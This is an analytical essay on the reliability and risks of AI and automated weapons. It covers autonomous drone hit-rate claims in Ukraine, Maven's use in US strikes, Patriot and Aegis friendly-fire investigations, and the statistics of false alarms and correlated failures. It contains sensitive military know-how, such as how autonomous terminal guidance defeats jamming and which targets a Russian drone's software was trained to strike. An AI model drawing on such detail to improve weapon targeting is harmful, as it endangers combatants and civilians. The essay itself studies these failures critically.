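The best-known estimate of how much autonomous navigation helps drones in Ukraine comes from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Her March 2025 report for CSIS, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that it raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The report calls this a three- to fourfold increase, and Breaking Defense (2025) repeated that description. It is correct if the starting rate is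 20 percent, but from 10 percent the increase would be seven- to eightfold.

The estimate comes from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that the figures were correct. CSIS does not say which drones or how many flights the figures cover, or when the flights took place. The agreement is some evidence for the figures, but people in the same industry may be repeating the same number, and some of them sell the equipment.

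The software plausibly helps, because a drone that locks on from a kilometre away no longer needs its radio link. Jammers on valuable vehicles often cut that link within 200 to 300 metres, when the pilot needs it most. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the link can lag by two to three seconds, which makes it hard to hit a moving vehicle.

The size of the gain is harder to believe if the percentages cover every drone launched. Terminal guidance helps only once a drone is within sight of its target. If 75 of every 100 drones hit, no more than 25 can have been lost before that point to jamming, dead batteries or other causes. But Ukrainian commanders say that even their own side's jammers frequently interfere with their drones. The 70–80 percent may include only drones that reached lock-on range. If, for example, 40 of 100 drones are lost on the way and 45 of the other 60 hit,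 the success rate is 75 percent for drones that reached lock-on range but only 45 percent for all drones launched, which is the figure an army needs when deciding how many to buy.

CSIS also reports that units need one or two of these drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures may restate the same estimate rather than provide separate evidence, since a 75 percent success rate requires 1.3 drones per hit on average and a 12 percent rate requires about eight.

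A hit doesn't always destroy the target. The drones usually strike within what operators call a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point. A pilot may remain useful after the software has taken over, partly because the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system, lets the pilot nudge the drone towards thinner armour if the link still works.

The gain from AI enhancement depends on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise fly the drone. According to frontline operators, most missions with small, cheap drones have a 10 to 15 percent success rate, but very skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their usual rate. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while it produced about 2 million drones of all kinds. If commanders gave the few AI-enhanced drones to their best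 units, part of the apparent gain came from the pilots' skill.

Even so, the software could be very useful to an army short of trained pilots. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. An improvement to the software can also reach every drone that runs it, whereas skilled pilots can pass on their experience only to the people they teach.

Other reports are less favourable. In an earlier article, Breaking Defense found that after more than four months of testing at the front, neither side's AI-assisted drones seemed to have a measurable effect. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* says that Ukraine's AI drones "can't hit moving trucks yet", while the CSIS report describes systems that can strike vehicles moving at 64 or 80 kilometres an hour. Those speeds may be correct for certain products under good conditions, but they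 are little guide to how often an ordinary unit hits a moving truck in ordinary field conditions.

Matviyuk's statement that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets doesn't contradict CSIS either, because he was describing a harder task. In most of the attacks behind the CSIS estimate, a person finds the target and the software only has to keep tracking it. If the software also had to find the target and did so 45 percent of the time, and guidance then succeeded 75 percent of the time, the drone would hit about 34 percent of targets. These figures are only illustrative, since Matviyuk gave no count of attempts either. No newer public estimate appears to be based on a count of flights.

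### Improving drones with combat experience

Skydio, an American drone maker, did badly in Ukraine at first. Its X2 drone followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan against enemies with little jamming equipment. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, so Russian jammers could cut its link, and the company's reputation suffered. Skydio's staff say they had warned about this weakness.

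Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 and used what it learned in a new drone, the X10D, which resists jamming and can navigate without GPS. The drone estimates its movement by tracking features on the ground with its cameras. This method used to work only below 30 metres, where those features are easy to see, but Skydio extended it to 300 metres with better software and a large amount of its own data. The company has sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

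In 2024, Shield AI's V-BAT drone passed a test against seven powerful jammers running at once. It then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and found a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian rockets struck. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the drones, although the company could make only 120 a year. These accounts come largely from manufacturers. Orders from an army at war are better evidence than manufacturers' praise, but they don't show how often the drones fail.

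Combat also supplies training data, but the data can quickly lose its value. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian volunteers, who later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from roadside cameras. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and most of the traffic stopped, the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and from different angles.

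The Avengers team then wrote common rules for labelling images and built a large dataset that other developers can use inside a protected system. A drone manufacturer, for instance, can ask for footage from the height at which its drone flies. The team also keeps a separate set of images for testing, including images of tanks in unfamiliar colours, behind bushes and under anti-drone nets. Without that separation, a model could score well by memorising images from its training data.

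CSIS reports that several small models, each for a particular kind of footage, have proved much more accurate than one large model for everything, but it gives no accuracy figures for them. The small models are also faster to retrain and suit the small computers aboard drones. Each one covers less, though, so someone has to choose the right model, and a change of camera may require a new one.

Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, is the fastest-learning system described in the report. Each station costs about $500. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then updates all the stations remotely. An attack drone would be harder to improve this way, because its recordings are often lost with it.

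### How long a gain lasts

CSIS reports that opponents can copy hardware within weeks, though encryption makes the software harder to copy. A side can also lose its advantage if the enemy finds a better decoy or a longer-range jammer.

Suppose an update raises a drone's hit rate from 30 to 60 percent until an enemy countermeasure brings the rate back to 30 percent. If the enemy needs eight weeks to find the countermeasure and the developers then need three weeks to respond, the average hit rate over the eleven-week cycle is about 52 percent. If the enemy needs three weeks and the developers eight, the average is about 38 percent. A large gain in a test can therefore become a small gain in a war if the developers respond slowly.

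In practice, learning cycles vary greatly in length. Zvook's team needs about a week to teach its stations a new sound, while Skydio's redesign took about two years. There seems to be no public record of one drone's hit rate from week to week, so nobody outside the armed forces can measure how quickly countermeasures cancel a gain. CSIS mentions constant retraining against new decoys and camouflage, which suggests that software gains don't last long without it.

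A new tactic can also raise the hit rate without better AI. Steckler notes that a growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, and jammers cannot block its signal. If a unit adopts these drones at the same time as new guidance software, the cable could be the reason for a higher hit rate. The cable also reduces the benefit of autonomy, because the pilot can keep steering until impact.

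### Missing launches and retired models

Ukraine had 257,000 verified hits in October 2026, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number of launches. That many hits would take about 340,000 launches at a success rate of 75 percent, or about 860,000 at 30 percent. The number of hits may also rise simply because units receive more drones.

A published error rate is hard to interpret when its denominator is unclear. CSIS gives Zvook a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent. If this means 1.6 percent of alerts, about one alert in 60 is false. If it means 1.6 percent of harmless sounds, a station that examines 1,000 such sounds a day will produce 16 false alerts, perhaps more than the number of real drones it detects. The first reading seems more likely for a network that air-defence crews rely on, but CSIS doesn't specify which it means.

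Average results can also improve without any drone getting better, if an army learns which models to buy. If it uses equal numbers of three models that hit their targets 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time, the average is 40 percent. If it then stops buying the worst model and divides its orders equally between the other two, the average rises to 50 percent. Anyone who later studies only the models still in use will underestimate how often new models fail.

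Soldiers and companies have reasons to report success, and they can also overstate it by mistake. A pilot whose video cuts out just before impact may wrongly believe that the drone hit, and a manufacturer may report a high success rate because it hears mostly from satisfied units. Ukraine's checks on recorded hits should catch some of the pilots' mistakes.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Hit rates don't measure whether better software makes attacks safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and the American news site The Intercept, examined this using US strikes in Somalia. Maven's software for recognising objects in drone video arrived there in December 2017, and the investigation compared the two years before with the two years after.

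| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | over 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. The minimum number of civilians killed per strike also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths were due to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

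The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine of 64 before to a little over 30 of 153 after, but this is weak evidence that the risk per strike increased. If the risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in four. The counts are also of alleged strikes and minimum deaths, and they could change as people learn more about individual attacks.

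The rules for strikes had changed too. In March 2017 the Trump administration exempted parts of Somalia from a requirement that commanders be nearly certain no civilians would die. Looser rules can increase both the number of strikes and the share that harm civilians, even if the software stays the same. Suppose commanders have 60 clear opportunities to strike, each with a 10 percent risk of harming civilians, and 90 doubtful ones, each with a 30 percent risk. Under strict rules they carry out only the 60 clear strikes, and about six harm civilians. Under loose rules they carry out all 150, and about 33 harm civilians, which raises the share from 10 to 22 percent.

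The US military also keeps secret how many of the 153 strikes used Maven. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars of the time. Maven's first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so the training data should at least have covered similar landscapes.

Shabibi is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the same figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. The software may have contributed to the larger number of strikes by helping commanders find more targets. It may also have prevented some mistakes that the looser rules would otherwise have allowed. To separate these effects, investigators would need to know which strikes used Maven, what it detected and which rules applied. They would need the same information about attacks that commanders considered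 but called off.

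## Accident investigations of early systems

Accident investigators interview crews and examine logs, wreckage and program code, so they can sometimes find out what a weapon's software detected or what its crew believed at the time. Counts of strikes and crashes rarely show this. The Patriot air-defence system has an unusually full public record of such investigations, from two wars. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to fire at an incoming missile, and in 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft.

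### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans and wounding 97 people. A Patriot battery was protecting the air base nearby, but it launched no missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The best account of why is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. Its reviewers analysed the program code and checked the Army's correction with their own calculations.

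A Patriot radar first searches a wide area of sky. When it detects an object that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where the object will be next. It then processes only signals from the range gate, a small area around that position. An object that appears inside the gate counts as a confirmed Scud. If the computer puts the gate in the wrong place, it ignores the real missile.

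The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell short by about one second in every twelve days of running. The resulting error in the gate's position was

shift of the gate ≈ *v* × 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ × *t*

where *v* is the missile's speed and *t* is the time since the crew last restarted the computer. The reviewers' figures correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

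| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of operation, the gate had shifted by half its width and the target fell outside it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far.

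The fault had done little harm in the conditions the designers expected. They built the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and they expected crews to move it after a few hours. After four hours, the same rounding would have shifted the gate by about nine metres for a target at that speed. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in one place for days and faced missiles travelling at about five times the speed of sound. The problem closely resembled distribution shift, although nobody had trained this software on examples.

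Israeli data revealed the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had refused to do for fear that they might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office in Alabama received data from the Israelis showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for so long, but they corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. Arranging transport in a war took time, and the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the barracks was hit.

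A crew could also have avoided the problem without new software. Turning the computer off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Three restarts a day would have kept the shift below 55 metres and interrupted protection for less than five minutes in total. But on 21 February the project office warned users only that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without specifying how long that was. Officials had not used the Israeli data to work out the limit, although the calculation was simple. Eight hours gave a 20 percent shift, so 20 hours would give 50 percent. They assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

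The engineers later ran an endurance test to look for other faults that appear only after long use. Their correction dealt with the rounding error, but the accidents that followed had more in common with the failure to get the warning to the crew in a usable form.

### What the Army did with its experience

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. It fires only if an operator authorises the engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where identification is much harder, and the Army originally told crews not to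 use the automatic mode.

That changed in 1991, because Scuds arrived too quickly for people to work through each step of an engagement. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds the Patriots had destroyed, but the Army was pleased with the results and came to rely on the automatic mode. There were also stories of Patriots nearly firing on friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode and argued his case with the people responsible for the system and its training, but he did not persuade them. Over the next decade the Army put less experienced soldiers in the crews and trained them less.

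The Army's operational tests showed that Patriot's software sometimes confused one kind of flying object with another. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that developers did not fully correct this problem and that the test findings did not reach crew training or tactical procedures. Crews could therefore go on believing that the system would never mistake an aircraft for a missile.

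Hawley has a personal stake in this story, since it ends with him being proved right. The anecdote in which an Army investigator says the 1992 paper had predicted everything also comes from him. But the official inquiries into the 2003 accidents support his main points about training and trust.

### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew whose main task was to protect ground troops was watching for ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen aboard the second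 Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American personnel. The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and lack of an IFF reply, among other characteristics. It applied its criteria correctly, but they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

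Several safeguards had failed before the symbol appeared. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures triggered no cockpit warning. Allied aircraft also carried a second, unencrypted IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes needed to use it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and had poor information about other aircraft in the air. The planners of the Tornado's route home had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

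The board listed eight contributing factors. It was certain that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the attack, and thought that waiting probably would have too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not taught them to identify false alarms. They obeyed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

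The board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should work for every kind of failure. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said these recommendations were being implemented. Most would reduce the number of aircraft that fail to answer an IFF challenge, but changing the Patriot's criteria was up to the Americans.

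### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, American commanders wanted a human check before any Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This seemed to give people a veto without slowing the system much.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer supervising several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

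The precaution taken after the first accident therefore contributed to the second, ten days later. Because of it, an ordinary preparatory order would now fire the weapon, and the officer who gave the order either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. The closest equivalent in software is a regression, though here the faulty update was to a procedure. A rehearsal with a false track might have exposed the problem in an afternoon, but a unit at war has few opportunities to rehearse.

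*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, because it believed he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The board knew there was no missile, while the officer had only seconds to work that out from a display he had been taught to trust. The board may be right about the evidence, but a reprimand would have corrected only one officer and left the ambiguous order in place.

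White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said that he did not hold "these young men responsible". The military took more than 20 months to release the findings because the general in charge of Central Command had asked for a review.

### Training, trust and 41,000 friendly flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles in the 2003 Iraq war. Over 30 days, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

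When the base rate, the share of real targets among everything a system examines, is this low, even rare errors can make up a large share of engagements. The software and its crews mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles in 41,000 flights, or one in every 20,500. Because there were only nine real missiles, those two attacks made up 18 percent of all engagements. The error rate per encounter is hard to establish, because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several of the roughly 60 batteries.

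The Defense Science Board blamed poor IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with little information from other radars, and that its operation was largely automatic. An Army lessons-learned briefing reached similar conclusions, describing electronic identification as having "low reliability" and some air-defence skills as "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing recommended identifying aircraft by procedural methods instead, and the Defense Science Board likewise wanted safe return corridors for aircraft.

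The Army's own inquiry was harsher about training. In passages Hawley quotes, it criticised "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. A crew could qualify by performing the drills correctly without ever facing a convincing false alarm. General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

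The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. Laboratory experiments on automation bias suggest the same. Hawley thinks that a system that nominally needs supervision is in practice fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained. He also doesn't want people to approve every shot, since a large missile attack would overwhelm them. He instead favours crews with more expertise, who have practised on difficult cases and know when to trust the system and when to check it.

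The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, responded immediately by taking away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile can arrive before a battery gets permission to fire. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how the restriction would have affected the defence against them.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that the Patriot system could be wrong, added more oversight of engagement decisions and introduced training scenarios based on the two accidents of 2003. Trainees learned to question the computer's classifications. But the courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming really proficient. In operational tests of new Patriot software, soldiers still made similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script. If Hawley is right, the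 Army had learned more about recognising those two accidents than about handling unfamiliar ones.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the aircraft correctly. Its recordings showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but members of the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The captain had only minutes to decide whether to fire, while his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had taken off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used, and it did not answer radio warnings.

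The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. An operator had also picked up a military code, but it probably came from another aircraft, which was on the ground. The system's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crew members had to compare successive altitude readings. The inquiry recommended improving the displays.

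The Patriot crews in 2003 trusted incorrect computer output, while the *Vincennes* crew misinterpreted data that was largely correct. People made the decision to fire in both the Tornado and *Vincennes* shootdowns, so requiring a human decision would not have prevented either. Ships have misidentified aircraft much more recently too. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes a Middle East deployment during which an Aegis cruiser of the same class as *Vincennes* shot down an F/A-18F from the carrier it was escorting, the *Truman*.

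### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home after a day at an olive press when helicopters attacked their vehicle. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

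Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven's computer vision detected the vehicle after people had missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The account of Maven's role comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project. Barakat gave his own account to NPR in 2019. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, which it opened after NPR investigated.

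If Manson's account is accurate, the software may have made no mistake. There was a vehicle, and Maven detected it, but a picture of a moving vehicle could not show whether the men in it were a threat. A commander in the middle of a dangerous raid may have read too much into the detection, particularly if the vehicle seemed to have appeared from nowhere. Or he may have had other information that made the attack seem justified.

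An investigator would need the video, the label and confidence score that Maven gave the vehicle, and a record of what the commander was told to decide between these explanations. The investigator would also want to know whether the commander would have found the vehicle without Maven. If not, better detection led directly to the attack, even though it would not count as a software error.

### Minab, 2026

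An American missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard military compound. Because the American military was using Maven and Claude, many critics suspected that AI had chosen the target.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on accounts from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. The compound was probably on a list of fixed targets that American analysts had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings, but the analysts either missed this information or failed to add it to the database. People would have checked the target again in the last day or two before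 the strike, but if they compared it only with the old record, they had little reason to doubt it.

This is a plausible and very harmful example of stale data. But much of the account is based on how the military normally handles such targets, not on documents showing how it handled this one. Albergotti's sources were also unsure whether anyone had asked for computer vision to compare new images of the site with old ones. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Pete Hegseth to ask how far the military had relied on AI.

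Even if the sources are right about the database, the software could have contributed. Maven compresses hours or days of planning into minutes, so an outdated entry that would once have waited for a second check might go through too quickly for anyone to question it. Albergotti's report does not show that this happened. Investigators would need Maven's logs and accounts from the people who approved the strike to establish whether it did.

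Albergotti also suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because it could have examined more images or searched the internet. The Vals AI experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in most of its tries. But the test did not use business listings or older images for comparison. A system designed to look for changes at listed sites might well have done better, if someone had switched it on and acted on its warnings.

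### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

The strike of 6 July 2026 left more physical evidence than Barisha or Minab, but most of the people who have examined the evidence work for one side in the war. According to Meduza's summary of the New York Times investigation, the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. It exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia is testing a new AI weapon. There are the first victims") reports that it hit the wall of a neighbouring building.

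Reporters photographed an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in each of two other Molniya drones that had not exploded. Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. This is good evidence that Russia was putting capable computers in these drones. The Times did not publish pictures of wreckage from the drone that killed the three people, so the link between its computer and their deaths depends more heavily on statements by Ukrainian officials.

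As with the V2U, the missing antennas don't prove that software chose the aim point. Ukrainian specialists found better evidence in an unencrypted computer module, which held pictures of the terrain and code that they said showed which kinds of object the software was trained to attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the drone could choose its own aim point. The code cannot show what this drone detected in its last seconds, and the drone may have hit the wall while still trying to find the station.

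Some accounts dropped qualifications as they were repeated. According to Rzeczpospolita, the CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar said that, if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider reports her judgement without the condition.

Although nobody could have called off the drone in flight, Ukraine knew that such attacks were likely. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) had reported Beskrestnov's warning on 3 July, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been testing the drones there since May. But jamming had no effect on them, and radio-signal detectors could not find them. By 9 July Ukrainian forces had shot one down, the first confirmed interception of this version, according to *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (Euromaidan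 Press, 2026).

The Ukrainians may have learned more from the attacks than the Russians did. They recovered drones that had failed to explode and could read their software, while the drones sent nothing back to Russia. Russian engineers could have learned from the news that one had hit a wall, but probably not why. Fixing the fault that caused this would also make the weapon better at striking petrol stations, which people had chosen as its destinations.

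### Failure modes across the cases

The table separates findings from official inquiries (the first four rows) from reported or suspected causes (the last three).

| Case | Misclassification | Stale data | Software fault | Enemy interference | Misplaced trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | By the crew | No; a code probably came from another aircraft | None found; poor displays | None with the data, but a gun battle was under way | In mistaken reports from crew members |
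| Dhahran, 1991 | No; the computer lost the Scud | No; the corrected software arrived late | Yes, in converting the time | None found | In the assumption that crews ran batteries briefly |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft taken for an anti-radiation missile | No; IFF codes were missing | Criteria too broad | Not among the eight factors | In the computer's classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | None reported | False track from radar interference | None reported | In the track and the standby procedure |
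| Barisha, 2019 | Disputed; the vehicle was real | None reported | None reported | None reported | Possible, but not established |
| Minab, 2026 | School treated as part of a military site | Yes, according to unnamed sources | Role of software disputed | None reported | In an old target list, according to the same sources |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Probably in navigation | None reported | Not established |

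The column for enemy interference is nearly empty, but interference may be more common than this suggests. A successful decoy usually makes a weapon waste a shot or miss a real target, and armies rarely hold a public inquiry into either. They investigate when a weapon kills their own side or its allies, or when many civilians die and journalists find out. Britain and the United States both investigated the deaths of the two airmen in the Tornado. Barakat has still not received the results of the second review of his case.

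For the same reason, nobody can calculate a failure rate from these seven cases. An inquiry or Hawley identified misplaced trust in four of them, but that does not mean it causes four in seven accidents, since it may simply be something investigators know how to look for. A comparison would also need cases without accidents. Patriot crews with the same training and the same habit of firing early also engaged nine real missiles in 2003, and some of those missiles might have got through if the crews had stopped to check.

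Accident investigations also leave out the accidents that people prevented. Suppose software classified 20 friendly aircraft as missiles during a war, and crews recognised the mistake in 18 cases and fired in two. Investigators would examine the two shootdowns and find that the crew had trusted the computer both times, although crews had overruled 90 percent of its false alarms. If crews had faced only two false alarms and fired at both, the accident reports could look the same. An army could tell these situations apart by recording every engagement that a crew called off and checking afterwards what the target had been.

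## From error rates to military risk

An accident investigation explains how a weapon killed the wrong people, but a commander deciding whether to use that kind of weapon again needs to know how much harm to expect. The error rate alone can't answer this, because the same rate can result in very little harm or a great deal, depending on what the software is analyzing, how often it makes decisions and how quickly people can stop it.

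### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a recogniser flags 95 percent of real targets and 5 percent of all other objects. It searches a district with 10,000 objects, 100 of which are targets. It flags 95 of the targets and 495 of the other 9,900 objects, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16 percent, are correct.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

*P*(target | alarm) = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

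Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of targets the software finds, and *f* is the share of other objects it wrongly flags. The table gives results for this recogniser and for one with a tenth of its false-positive rate.

| Base rate | Alarms that are right, *f* = 5% | Alarms that are right, *f* = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 16% |

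The software is the same throughout each column. If testers try the first recogniser on a range where half the vehicles are tanks, 95 percent of its alarms will be right. They may then expect the same over a road full of refugees, where nearly all of its alarms would be false. Finding more targets hardly helps, because even if the recogniser found every target in the district, only 17 percent of its alarms would be right. Developers gain far more by cutting false positives, even if the recogniser then misses some targets.

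A second look can also help. Before any alarm, the odds that an object in the district is a target are 1 to 99. An alarm is 19 times as likely for a target as for anything else, so it raises the odds to 19 to 99. A second, independent alarm raises them to 361 to 99, or about 78 percent. But the next image from the same camera is not independent, because a tractor under netting will still look like a tank. A scout on the ground would be a much better check.

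### The number of decisions

The expected number of mistakes is the error rate multiplied by the number of decisions. Steckler reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. There is no public figure for how many of those targets were wrong. If one in 100 was wrong, there were three or four wrong strikes a day and about 130 in total.

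Faster software can therefore do more harm even if it makes fewer mistakes per decision. With Maven, the number of targets processed each day reportedly rose from under 100 to 5,000. If the error rate stayed at 1 percent, the number of wrong targets would rise from about one a day to 50. The rate would have to fall to 0.02 percent to keep the number at one. The rate could easily rise instead, because people have less time to check. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day can spend five hours on each of 100 targets, but only six minutes on each of 5,000. Commanders don't attack every target that staff process, so some of these mistakes would do no harm.

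A very low error rate can also mislead people unused to such numbers. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) notes that officials might reasonably think a weapon safe if tests showed a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly unit. If each of the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had observed all 41,000 coalition flights, there would have been 2.46 million chances for a mistake, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have produced 246 shootdowns. The Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft, and Army investigators called even that record unacceptable.

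### When every drone has the same flaw

Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with an independent 1 percent chance of failing. It will lose about 10. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so the army will lose more than 20 in fewer than one such launch in 500.

Now suppose that the drones all run a model with the same flaw, and that they fail only together, in a certain kind of light that occurs on one day in 100. The average loss is still 10 drones per launch, but the army loses none on 99 days and all 1,000 on the other. If it launches every day, it has a 63 percent chance of losing the whole fleet at least once within 100 days. Officials who know only the average failure rate cannot tell these two fleets apart.

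Most real fleets probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two drones, the variance of the number lost is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

where *N* is the number of drones and *p* is the chance that any one of them fails. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation in the example from about 3 to more than 10. A very slight tendency to fail together therefore matters a good deal in a large fleet.

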